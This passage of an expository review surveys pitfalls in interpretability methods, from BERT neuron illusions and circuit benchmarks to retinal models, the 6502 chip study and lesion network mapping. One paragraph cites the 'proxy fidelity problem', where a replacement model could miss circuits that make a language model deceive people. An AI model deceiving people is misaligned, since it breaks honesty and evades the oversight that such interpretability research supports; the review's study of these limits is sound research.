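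Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activity, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything. But some word patterns held in all four datasets, so not every apparent meaning was an illusion. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

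*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later followed that advice. It studied neurons that predict a particular next word, using text from many sources, and checked that the examples activating each neuron most strongly came from at least two sources. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could respond most strongly in only one kind of text, in which case its top examples might all come from one source.

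Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem with simplified versions of a network. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then compressed the information that an attention head compares between positions to as few as four numbers per position. The simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but its predictions often differed on new arrangements, where the original remained almost perfect.

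Another simplification, which made a head attend to a single position, matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Predictions based on it would therefore have overestimated the original's performance on deeper nesting, whereas predictions based on the previous simplification would have underestimated the original.

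Friedman and colleagues suggest that compression can discard a feature that is important on new inputs because it accounts for little of the variance on familiar ones. In models trained on Java code, the worst case was an attention head that helps complete words used earlier. With that head compressed, the model agreed with the original on 75% of such predictions in Java and as few as 61% in other programming languages. The models were small, and fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might have narrowed the gap.

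The issue has become more important as researchers have begun to rely on replacement models. Barez and colleagues call it the proxy fidelity problem. In their example, researchers search a replacement model for circuits that make a model deceive people. Even if they find none, the original could still contain one, because a replacement model that matches the original on ordinary text may diverge from it on the unusual prompts that would trigger deception.

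### Flickering squares and photographs

Physiologists who study the retina have long had to choose between inputs that are easy to analyse and inputs that an animal would normally see. They often show the retina white noise, a screen of squares that flicker at random, and fit a model to the response of a ganglion cell, one of the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The standard model, like that of a V1 simple cell, converts a weighted sum of the light into a firing rate. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues write in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision* that such models tend to generalise poorly to new stimuli, especially natural ones.

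One reason is that many ganglion cells do not simply add up light. Suppose a cell covers two equal areas, and we write +1 for a brighter area and −1 for a darker one. A cell that adds the two responds the same way as a cell that first ignores anything negative, as long as both areas brighten together:

| Left and right areas | Simple sum | Sum after ignoring negatives |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 2 |
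| +1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |

The two models differ only when there is contrast within the cell's field of view, as there often is in a photograph. Liu, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2022), in *Simple model for encoding natural images by retinal ganglion cells*, note that physiologists have seen this behaviour in many cells, using striped patterns whose light and dark bars swap places, but that standard models leave it out.

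How much testing on new inputs matters depends on the cell. In *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) mapped the receptive fields of several hundred mouse ganglion cells with white noise, then flashed photographs at them. The standard model predicted some cells' responses much better than others'. A physiologist who had tested only a few of the cells it predicted well might have judged the model adequate.

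Stimuli other than white noise can also hide what a cell does. Friedman and colleagues cite retinal neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. A physiologist could never have identified that function with the simple bars and grids of earlier experiments.

A model fitted to one kind of stimulus can also fail on another because the cell processes the two differently. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* fitted models to marmoset cells using either white noise or natural movies. Models with spatial filters from one kind of stimulus were less accurate on the other. With natural movies, all the cell types showed stronger suppression from the area around the centre of their receptive fields, and one type also had a larger receptive field. The paper takes these differences as a sign that the retina adapts.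 I am a little cautious about that interpretation because the best linear filter for a nonlinear cell can change with the stimulus even if nothing in the cell has changed.

The retina work also suggests a remedy, which is to choose test inputs that engage the suspected missing mechanism. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* divides each cell's receptive field into smaller units and fits the model to flashed stripes, which drive those units strongly, before applying it to natural images. *A Virtual Retina for Studying Population Coding* fits models of 492 mouse cells to white noise and natural scenes together, then tests them on new scenes and on drifting stripes, a kind of stimulus not used in the fitting.

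### Crabs under stress

The crab's pyloric rhythm, which drives part of its stomach, is much the same from one animal to the next, even though the circuit properties that produce it differ. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the parameters that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals, including how strongly neurons drive one another and how easily current flows through their membranes.

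Marder's laboratory warmed the circuit, changed its acidity and raised the potassium around it. The rhythm survived large changes in every animal, but it broke down, or "crashed", under extreme conditions, and the crashes revealed differences between the animals. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* also describes circuits that produce nearly identical rhythms in normal conditions but crash differently after extreme changes in temperature.

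Unlike the retina, the crab's circuit is not misleading about its ordinary behaviour. But one account of the rhythm can be right for every animal between, say, a cool tide and a warm one without predicting which animal's rhythm will fail first outside that range. A language model's weights do not vary from one run to the next, but two models that behave alike on ordinary prompts may fail differently on unusual ones.

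How extreme a test should be depends on the conditions the system might encounter, which can differ even between related animals. Two species of crab both produce a regular pyloric rhythm at 21°C, but *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* found that their tolerance of temperature depends on where they live.

### Stating a range and measuring it

A researcher might reply that an explanation with a stated range isn't false because it fails outside that range. If someone claims to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one name occurs twice and another once, sentences in which a name occurs three times are not counterexamples. I think this is correct. Jeffress's model, for example, is still a good explanation of how barn owls locate sounds.

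But the reply works only if the researcher states the range before seeing the failures, in terms that someone else can apply to a new input. "Sentences that use this mechanism" doesn't meet the second condition, because every failure would then fall outside the range. A range based on the appearance of the prompts can also be wrong, as the IOI prompts about "the keys" showed. And a narrow range may be of little use for predicting what a model will do on untried prompts.

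The range is something researchers can measure. The most direct way is to change one property of the input in steps. Rai, Geva and Yao did this for entity binding with eight boxes, changing which box the question was about. These are the scores in Qwen2.5 for the circuit found on questions about the first box, next to those of the circuit made for each position:

| Box in the question | First-box circuit | Circuit made for that position |
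|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3rd | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5th | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8th | 0.27 | 0.93 |

Judged by its own score, the first-box circuit seems to work fairly well through the seventh box and fail at the eighth. Compared with the other circuits, it already does worse at the second box, although the gap of 0.22 is about as large as the highest noise threshold for this task. By either measure, "how Qwen2.5 remembers what is in each box" would be too broad a title for the circuit.

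Software can make such checks routine. *CircuitKIT* includes a transfer ratio, which compares a circuit's faithfulness on its original task with its faithfulness on a related one. *CircuitKIT* pairs ordinary IOI with IOI spread over two sentences, and questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with similar questions about biology. Reports of such a ratio should include both scores, because a circuit that is equally unfaithful on both tasks would get a ratio of 1.

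Researchers can also repeat the search on the new inputs and compare the resulting circuit with the original. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers, measuring overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Its method leaves out parts whose membership is unstable, and the resulting circuits were generally more consistent across altered sets of photographs than those from ordinary searches. Both methods gave highly variable results on one set of unusual images.

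Rai, Geva and Yao argue that researchers should define the range of inputs an explanation covers by first finding which prompts the model processes alike, then describing what those prompts have in common. This avoids assuming that the model handles everything people call one task in the same way. However, someone still has to describe each group, and it is not yet clear how to assign a new prompt to one. Tracing the new prompt's circuit might help. Franco and colleagues' method does this in a single run of the model, and a researcher could then compare the circuit with those of the known groups.

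These measurements cover only the changes that someone thought to make. They also depend on the search method. When two searches on GPT-2 small return different circuits, there is no known correct answer to show whether the model's mechanism changed or the search was wrong.

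## Methods tested where the right answer is known

One way to check whether a search method is reliable is to try it on a system whose workings are already known. Another is to run it on a system with nothing to find, a null control that the digital sphinx lacked.

### Donkey Kong on a dissected chip

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s microprocessor that ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. The Visual6502 group dissolved the casing of one of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

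*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) treats a simulated chip as if it were an animal, with the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its three behaviours. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineers can describe a processor at every level, from transistors to logic gates to the registers that hold numbers.

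They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still ran. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 or so mattered for only one or two games. The transistors carry out small, general operations, such as adding two binary digits, and each game happens to depend on a different selection of them, so it would be misleading to call one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". The results are correct for the games tested, but they probably don't generalize to a fourth game, and they don't show what each transistor does.

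Jonas and Kording next tested tuning curves, which plot a cell's activity against some property of the stimulus. They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen and found that some transistors were strongly tuned to it, with curves whose shape a V1 physiologist would recognise. However, each transistor is related only very indirectly to the brightness of the screen, and a separate chip produces the television signal, so the tuning doesn't usefully explain what the transistor does.

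They also estimated which regions of the chip influence which others using Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the present activity of another. The method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the engineers' description could not have told the true findings from the false ones.

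Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. A chip runs in step with a clock and passes most of its data through a few shared registers, so one broken part can easily stop everything, whereas brains (and language models) do much of their work in parallel and often have backups. The experiments can also be criticised because three complete games are complicated behaviours, and nobody controlled what the chip was computing at a given moment. An experimenter who could run short programs on the chip, such as one that only adds two numbers, would learn much more from the same lesions.

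The second objection is a good one, but it implies that full access to the parts was not enough. The experimenter would still need to guess what the chip computes before choosing which programs to run. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can write any prompt they like. But they also use ablation, tuning and connectivity estimates, and each of these methods produced something that looked like a finding on the chip.

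### Transformers with an answer key

Jonas and Kording had no numerical score for how close each method came to the truth. To compute one, researchers need a network with a known list of the parts that belong in the circuit. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) provided such networks with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Tracr sets the weights without training, so the program is an exact description of what the network does.

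One of these programs computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The compiled network has two layers, but the first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. The first MLP marks each x, and a single attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used this network and another, which reverses a list, to test three ways of searching for circuits. Their own method, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, cutting one connection at a time and restoring it if the output changes too much. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts can be removed. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each part. All three failed to recover all of the supposedly correct circuit, even in a network this small.

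Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the answer key. The key for the x-counting network included a connection that carries only the positions of the characters. A circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. The three searches used or approximated resample ablation, so they could not have detected it. When Miller and colleagues scored the searches against the connections that matter under resample ablation, all three recovered both circuits perfectly.

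Two of the searches rated whole parts, and Conmy and colleagues had converted those ratings into a circuit by including every connection between two important parts. This was another weakness in the scoring, because two parts can both be important without the connection between them mattering. Even accurate ratings of parts could therefore give the wrong connections. Miller and colleagues adapted these searches to rate connections directly.

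Knowing the program therefore isn't enough to determine the correct circuit. The researcher still has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task, and then use an ablation that matches that decision.

The perfect scores are also less impressive because compiled networks are unusually tidy. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, while trained networks tend to pack many features into overlapping directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine known circuits with more natural weights in *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers, each trained to follow a chosen program.

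Gupta and colleagues assign each step of a program to particular parts of the network. During training, they run the network on one input but replace the activity of one of those parts with its activity on a second input. They reward the network for giving the answer that the program would give if the corresponding step had received the second input. This trains the chosen parts to perform their assigned steps, but it doesn't stop other parts from contributing. They therefore also substitute the activity of parts outside the circuit and penalise the network if its output changes. One of the resulting models performs a version of the IOI task.

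The penalty makes the known circuit a reliable standard for testing methods, but it also makes the circuit easier to find. GPT-2 small has backup name movers that already contribute a little to the answer. A network trained so that nothing outside the circuit matters has no such components, which would make it harder for a search to identify the circuit.

*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), includes the InterpBench IOI model alongside ordinary language models. There, a search ranks all the connections by importance, and its score is the chance that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best searches scored about 0.8, so they ranked a connection that does nothing above one that belongs about one time in five.

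Ordinary models have no circuit known to be correct, so MIB measures faithfulness instead, using the integrated circuit-model distance (0 is ideal). For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best searches scored about 0.03, compared with about 0.75 for a random ranking. These scores are not directly comparable with those from models whose circuits are known, because the models differ. Still, the same kinds of search look almost flawless when judged by faithfulness and clearly imperfect when judged against a known circuit, as one would expect if faithful circuits can contain wrong parts or omit right ones.

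MIB also tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Methods that learn a direction from labelled examples did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's neurons.

### Autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders can be tested on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took models from the Pythia family, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on the activity of both versions.

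A common automated procedure scored the features. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "the word 'because'". A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the feature, and the feature counts as interpretable if the predictions are good. Features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and the autoencoders' reconstruction scores were also broadly similar.

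An autoencoder can find easily described features even in a random network, mostly because of the text. A given word always starts as the same list of numbers, and the random layers scramble that list without erasing it. Two occurrences of "because" therefore still produce similar activity, and the autoencoder can learn a feature for the word. Heap and colleagues checked this by using fresh random numbers for each occurrence of a word, so that two occurrences of "because" had nothing in common. The interpretability scores then fell to about chance.

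Features from random networks tended to respond to particular words. Trained networks, especially in later layers, had more features that responded to a wider range of words and so probably represented something more abstract. An average interpretability score hides this difference, since checking that a feature responds to the word "because" is at least as easy as checking that it represents an abstract idea.

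A clear label is therefore poor evidence that the network computes with a feature, since the label may describe a pattern in English that would show up in any network. Autoencoders may still find something real in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to the autoencoder instead of the model. It compares ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the feature directions or the pattern of when features are active stays at random values while training adjusts the rest. On real language-model activity, the partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour by editing features.

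The paper also tests autoencoders on artificial data made by adding together known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. How closely such data resemble a language model's activity is debatable, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct most of the activity without finding most of the features that produced it.

### Maps that do the work themselves

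A more ambitious claim is that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers test such claims with an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back.

An algorithm for the Mary and John task might have one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. For "Mary and John … John", the variable is "second" and the answer is "Mary". The researcher uses the map to read the variable from the network's activity, changes it to "first", translates the result back into activity and lets the network continue. If the network uses this variable, it should now answer "John". Interchange accuracy is the share of such changes after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

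Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect require each variable to lie along fixed directions in the activity. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, doesn't require the maps to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it.

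The proof works because an unrestricted map can do the computation itself. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activity at every layer, so the map can recover the sentence from the activity and compute which name is repeated. It also assumes that the later layers can produce any possible answer given suitable activity. After the researcher changes the variable, the map can therefore produce activity that makes the network output "John". The changes all succeed, even if the network has no variable for which name is repeated.

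The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but the map could be too complicated to learn. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks as maps and tested them on language models with random weights, which cannot do the IOI task. The maps still reached 100% interchange accuracy, so a researcher who relied on this score alone would conclude that the random models implement the algorithm.

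Brunton and colleagues' decoder similarly produced fly-like walking from a worm's connectome. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping the map linear, which limits what the map itself can compute. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and a linear map will miss a variable stored in some other form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how powerful a map should be.

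One practical check is to use the same kind of map to fit the algorithm to a random network. If the fit is as good as it is for the trained network, it isn't evidence about what training produced. A much better fit to the trained network is stronger evidence, although a second algorithm might fit that network equally well.

### The right effect through the wrong route

Even a linear intervention can succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers often look for a single direction in a layer's activity that carries a piece of information. They test it by subspace patching, which replaces the activity along that direction with its value from another input and leaves the other directions unchanged. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that the network stores the information along that direction.

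*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can go wrong. Two dimensions are enough for an example, and here they are two neurons, A and B. Neuron A varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron B would affect the output strongly but is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every input. The information that determines the output travels by a separate route, C, and the output is 2B + C.

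The network receives an input of −1, and we try to make it behave as though the input were +1:

| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Other input, +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch B alone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch the diagonal between A and B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Patching A or B alone does nothing, but patching along the diagonal direction, in which A and B rise together, appears to work perfectly. The two inputs differ along that direction because A differs, and patching that difference also changes B, which drives the output. The patch has therefore used a difference in A, which normally has no effect on the output, to change the output through B, a route the network never uses. C, which carries the information in normal operation, still has its original value.

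Such directions may be common in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons whose output goes into a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activity have no effect on the stream. Many of these can still vary with the input. An algorithm that searches for the direction with the largest patching effect is likely to combine one of them with a dormant direction.

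Makelov and colleagues found a misleading patching result in the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name to the name movers through the residual stream. An MLP along this path can read the signal, but the signal can reach the name movers without it. The researchers trained a direction inside such an MLP, and patching it moved the model's answer towards the other name. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. If the model really used the direction to pass on the signal, removing that part should have made little difference. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same check.

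Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended distributed alignment search, a popular method for learning such directions, in a reply arguing that the definition of an illusion is too broad. When a network spreads a variable over several neurons, a direction that tracks the variable correctly can also contain an inert part and a nearly dormant one, so the proposed check could reject a good explanation. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions.

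The two groups agree on the arithmetic in the table but disagree about whether splitting a direction into parts is a fair way to judge it, and about how often a carefully trained direction is misleading. A simpler warning sign in the example is that the patch sets B to 1, which no real input does. Comparing patched activity with its normal range would catch this case, but probably not one where the dormant neuron has a large output weight and needs to move only slightly.

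The illusion matters for completeness because it leaves out C. A researcher who accepted the diagonal would have an intervention that controls the behaviour perfectly, and so would have no reason to look for C.

### Brain maps that look alike

In January 2026 neuroscientists began arguing over whether lesion network mapping, a method that dates from 2015, would pass a null control. Researchers use it to try to explain why damage in different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom, by searching for a network connected to all the damaged places. By early 2026 they had published more than 200 papers using the method, and at least seven clinical trials were relying on it, some to choose where to stimulate patients' brains.

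The method needs only the location of each lesion from the patients' brain scans. Researchers place each lesion on a standard brain and look up which regions are active in step with that location in about 1,000 healthy people. They do this for every patient with the condition, then keep the regions connected to most of the lesions, often at least 75%.

Martijn van den Heuvel tried lesion network mapping on schizophrenia in late 2024. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, he noticed that a published map for psychosis resembled those for addiction and depression, then kept finding the same map for other conditions. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) measured the resemblance and found, for example, a correlation of 0.73 between the map for post-traumatic stress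 disorder and one for cognitive decline during brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

A brain with five regions is enough to show the cause. One region is a hub, which is connected fairly strongly to all the others:

| Lesion in | Hub | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

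Suppose one disorder results from lesions in P and R, and another from lesions in Q and S. If we count any value above 0.5 as a connection, the hub is the only region connected to both P and R, and the only one connected to both Q and S. The two disorders therefore get the same map, even though they have no lesion in common and nobody has a lesion in the hub.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues show that the full procedure reduces to nearly the same arithmetic:

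map = sum of the rows of M × C

M lists which regions each patient's lesions cover, and C is the table of connections in healthy people. Multiplying C by M picks out rows of C, which is the same in every study. As lesions accumulate in different places, the sum of the chosen rows approaches the sum of all the rows, which is a map of how well connected each region is. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number, the correlation with that map was already above 0.62. The shortcut reproduced the standard software's output almost exactly, with an average correlation of 0.96, in under ten seconds instead of 10 to 12 hours.

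Van den Heuvel and colleagues then ran null controls. They took one published study of lesions that had disrupted patients' sense of controlling their own actions, and replaced those lesions with lesions in completely random places 1,000 times. The median correlation between the random maps and the original was 0.84. The maps also stayed rather similar when the researchers randomised the connections in C but kept each region's number of connections. Among 102 published maps, 78 showed a significant trace of the general connectivity map. For maps whose lesions were available, nine basic properties of C explained 93% of the variance on average.

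The method's users reply that they already knew about the overlap and correct for it. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalysed their data after the critique. They said in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) that their studies include specificity tests, which compare the map for one condition with maps from other lesions. If every map contains the hub, the comparison should cancel it out. For instance, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compares maps from 21 cases of physical symptoms with maps from 97 other lesions and from random points of the same size. Fox conceded that nobody had published a clear guide to these analyses.

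Van den Heuvel and colleagues doubt that the comparison adds much. They simulated about 500,000 lesions and applied the usual tests. When the simulated lesions barely overlapped, 10% of sets gave a significant result, but with somewhat more overlap the share reached 97%. A set of lesions can therefore pass the tests because the lesions are close together, whether or not the damage involves a shared network.

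A better null model would preserve such clustering. Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed one along these lines, and *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar test, which moves each lesion to a random place 10,000 times while keeping its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions. A region stays on the map only if it is connected to more of the real lesions than it would be by chance. This sets a higher standard for hubs, which are connected to many lesions wherever the lesions fall, and a lower one for other regions.

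| Lesions | Number | Regions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the relay that feeds it |
| Amnesia | 43 | Cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering | 20 | Mainly the putamen |
| Migraine | 11 | None |
| A mixture from ten datasets | 100 | None |
| Synthetic | 100 | None |

The two bottom rows are null controls, and the test passes both. Cui and colleagues also tried the test on cases where neuroscientists already know roughly which networks to expect. They replaced the lesions with the brain areas that are active in healthy people during language, movement and social tasks, and the test recovered the expected network for each.

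Van den Heuvel's co-author Luca Cocchi told The Transmitter that the method is probably beyond saving, which is hard to reconcile with these results. But the results don't rescue the published maps. The migraine map from the original critique did not hold up. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also tested 78 maps against their own null models, and 70 did not differ from maps of random synthetic lesions even by a lenient standard. They also object to these null models in principle, arguing that random lesions all produce much the same map, so the null maps don't cover a meaningful range of alternatives.

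That objection seems too strong, because a narrow range of null maps makes a real departure from them easier to see. A more serious limit is that a region can pass Cui and colleagues' test just because the lesions cluster in or near it. Lesions that impair vision tend to be in the visual system, so finding the visual cortex confirms that the test works but doesn't show that the connections in C add any information beyond the lesions' locations.

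Predicting symptoms in new patients would test this directly. A map that uses connections should predict them better than a map of the lesions alone. Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, reports that his laboratory often sees this improvement, but a 2020 study found that the method could not predict behavioural deficits in stroke patients.

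## Different circuits that fit the same evidence

Even if a search method recovers the known circuit in a test network, on an ordinary model it may return just one of several circuits that would pass every test. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the term to explanations. An explanation of a given behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. Two explanations that both pass are incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

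If two circuits pass the same tests equally well but share only some of their parts, each omits something that the other includes, which bears directly on whether either is complete.

### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

To count the explanations that pass, Méloux and colleagues needed networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation had to say which logic gates the neurons compute, and there is more than one way to build XOR from simpler gates:

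| A | B | A or B | Not both | XOR, from the previous two | A without B | B without A | XOR, from the previous two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible sub-network alone and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every assignment of logic gates to neurons that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

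They also searched in the opposite order, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In these mappings, changing a step always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the labels. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Both labels fit perfectly, but neither describes the sum that the neuron actually carries. Some of the 85 circuits probably also contain others, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the options to one.

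Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The counts fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had fewer spare neurons. Language models also do many things with the same weights, so the problem might be milder in them, but nobody can count the circuits in one this way. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

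These tests are less strict than the ones researchers can apply to a language model. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on its own, even if parts of the network outside it also mattered. The subset test would probably have eliminated many of the 85.

### Rare words and common words

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence of randomly chosen words. After "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for a word, the model should output D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a fifth set that mixed the bands in natural proportions.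 They ran three searches on each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

All 75 circuits did well on the removal test: removing any one of them reduced the model's accuracy to below 0.5%. In the four larger models, every circuit also kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when run alone. But the circuits differed in ways that looked like specialisation. Circuits from the same band shared more connections than circuits from different bands, and in the larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits found on the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Someone could easily conclude from these results that the model has extra circuitry for rare words.

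To test this, Makou and colleagues started with a strict core, made up of the connections found for all five sets of words. They then added connections from one band's circuit that the core lacked, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The table gives these gains on a scale from 0 to 1, next to the overlap between circuits, where 1 means identical:

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
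|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The connections that seemed to serve one band helped the other bands almost as much, while the same number of random connections added at most 0.03.

The strict core recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model, because the search rarely found the same connections for all five sets. A looser core of connections found for at least three sets recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters.

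In the four larger models, the researchers also took the activity at the last word of a sequence from one band and put it into a run on a sequence from another band. The model then gave the first sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, and moving activity within a band worked no better.

Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, three searches on the same band agreed on only 21–27% of the connections, yet the circuits performed equally well. A search that cuts connections one at a time keeps only some of the alternatives, as with the inputs to an OR gate, and small differences between prompts can determine which ones it keeps. Backup paths in the model are one possible cause, but Makou and colleagues do not consider them proven here.

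The circuits had a small but statistically reliable advantage on their own band in all five models, of 0.016 to 0.029. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. That argument is weak for the three largest models, which could barely do the task under zero ablation and so had little room to show an advantage. When they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, connections again transferred well between bands, and the circuits had a reliable advantage on their own band in only one model, of 0.019.

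### Keeping components or keeping connections

Makou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons could have missed this pattern because of how researchers usually run a circuit alone. Suppose 50 connections lead out of an attention head and the search selects one. A researcher who evaluates by connection ablates the other 49. A researcher who evaluates by component keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit, so information can travel along connections that the search rejected.

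In the largest model, the strict core's accuracy was about 12% when evaluated by connection and about 97% when evaluated by component. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points. Evaluating by component can therefore make a circuit look nearly complete when it lacks most of the connections it needs.

A test that leaves more of the network intact does not always give a circuit a higher score. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher when they cut individual connections instead of whole outputs. This may be because cutting only whole outputs leaves extra connections in place, some of which carried signals that opposed the right answer.

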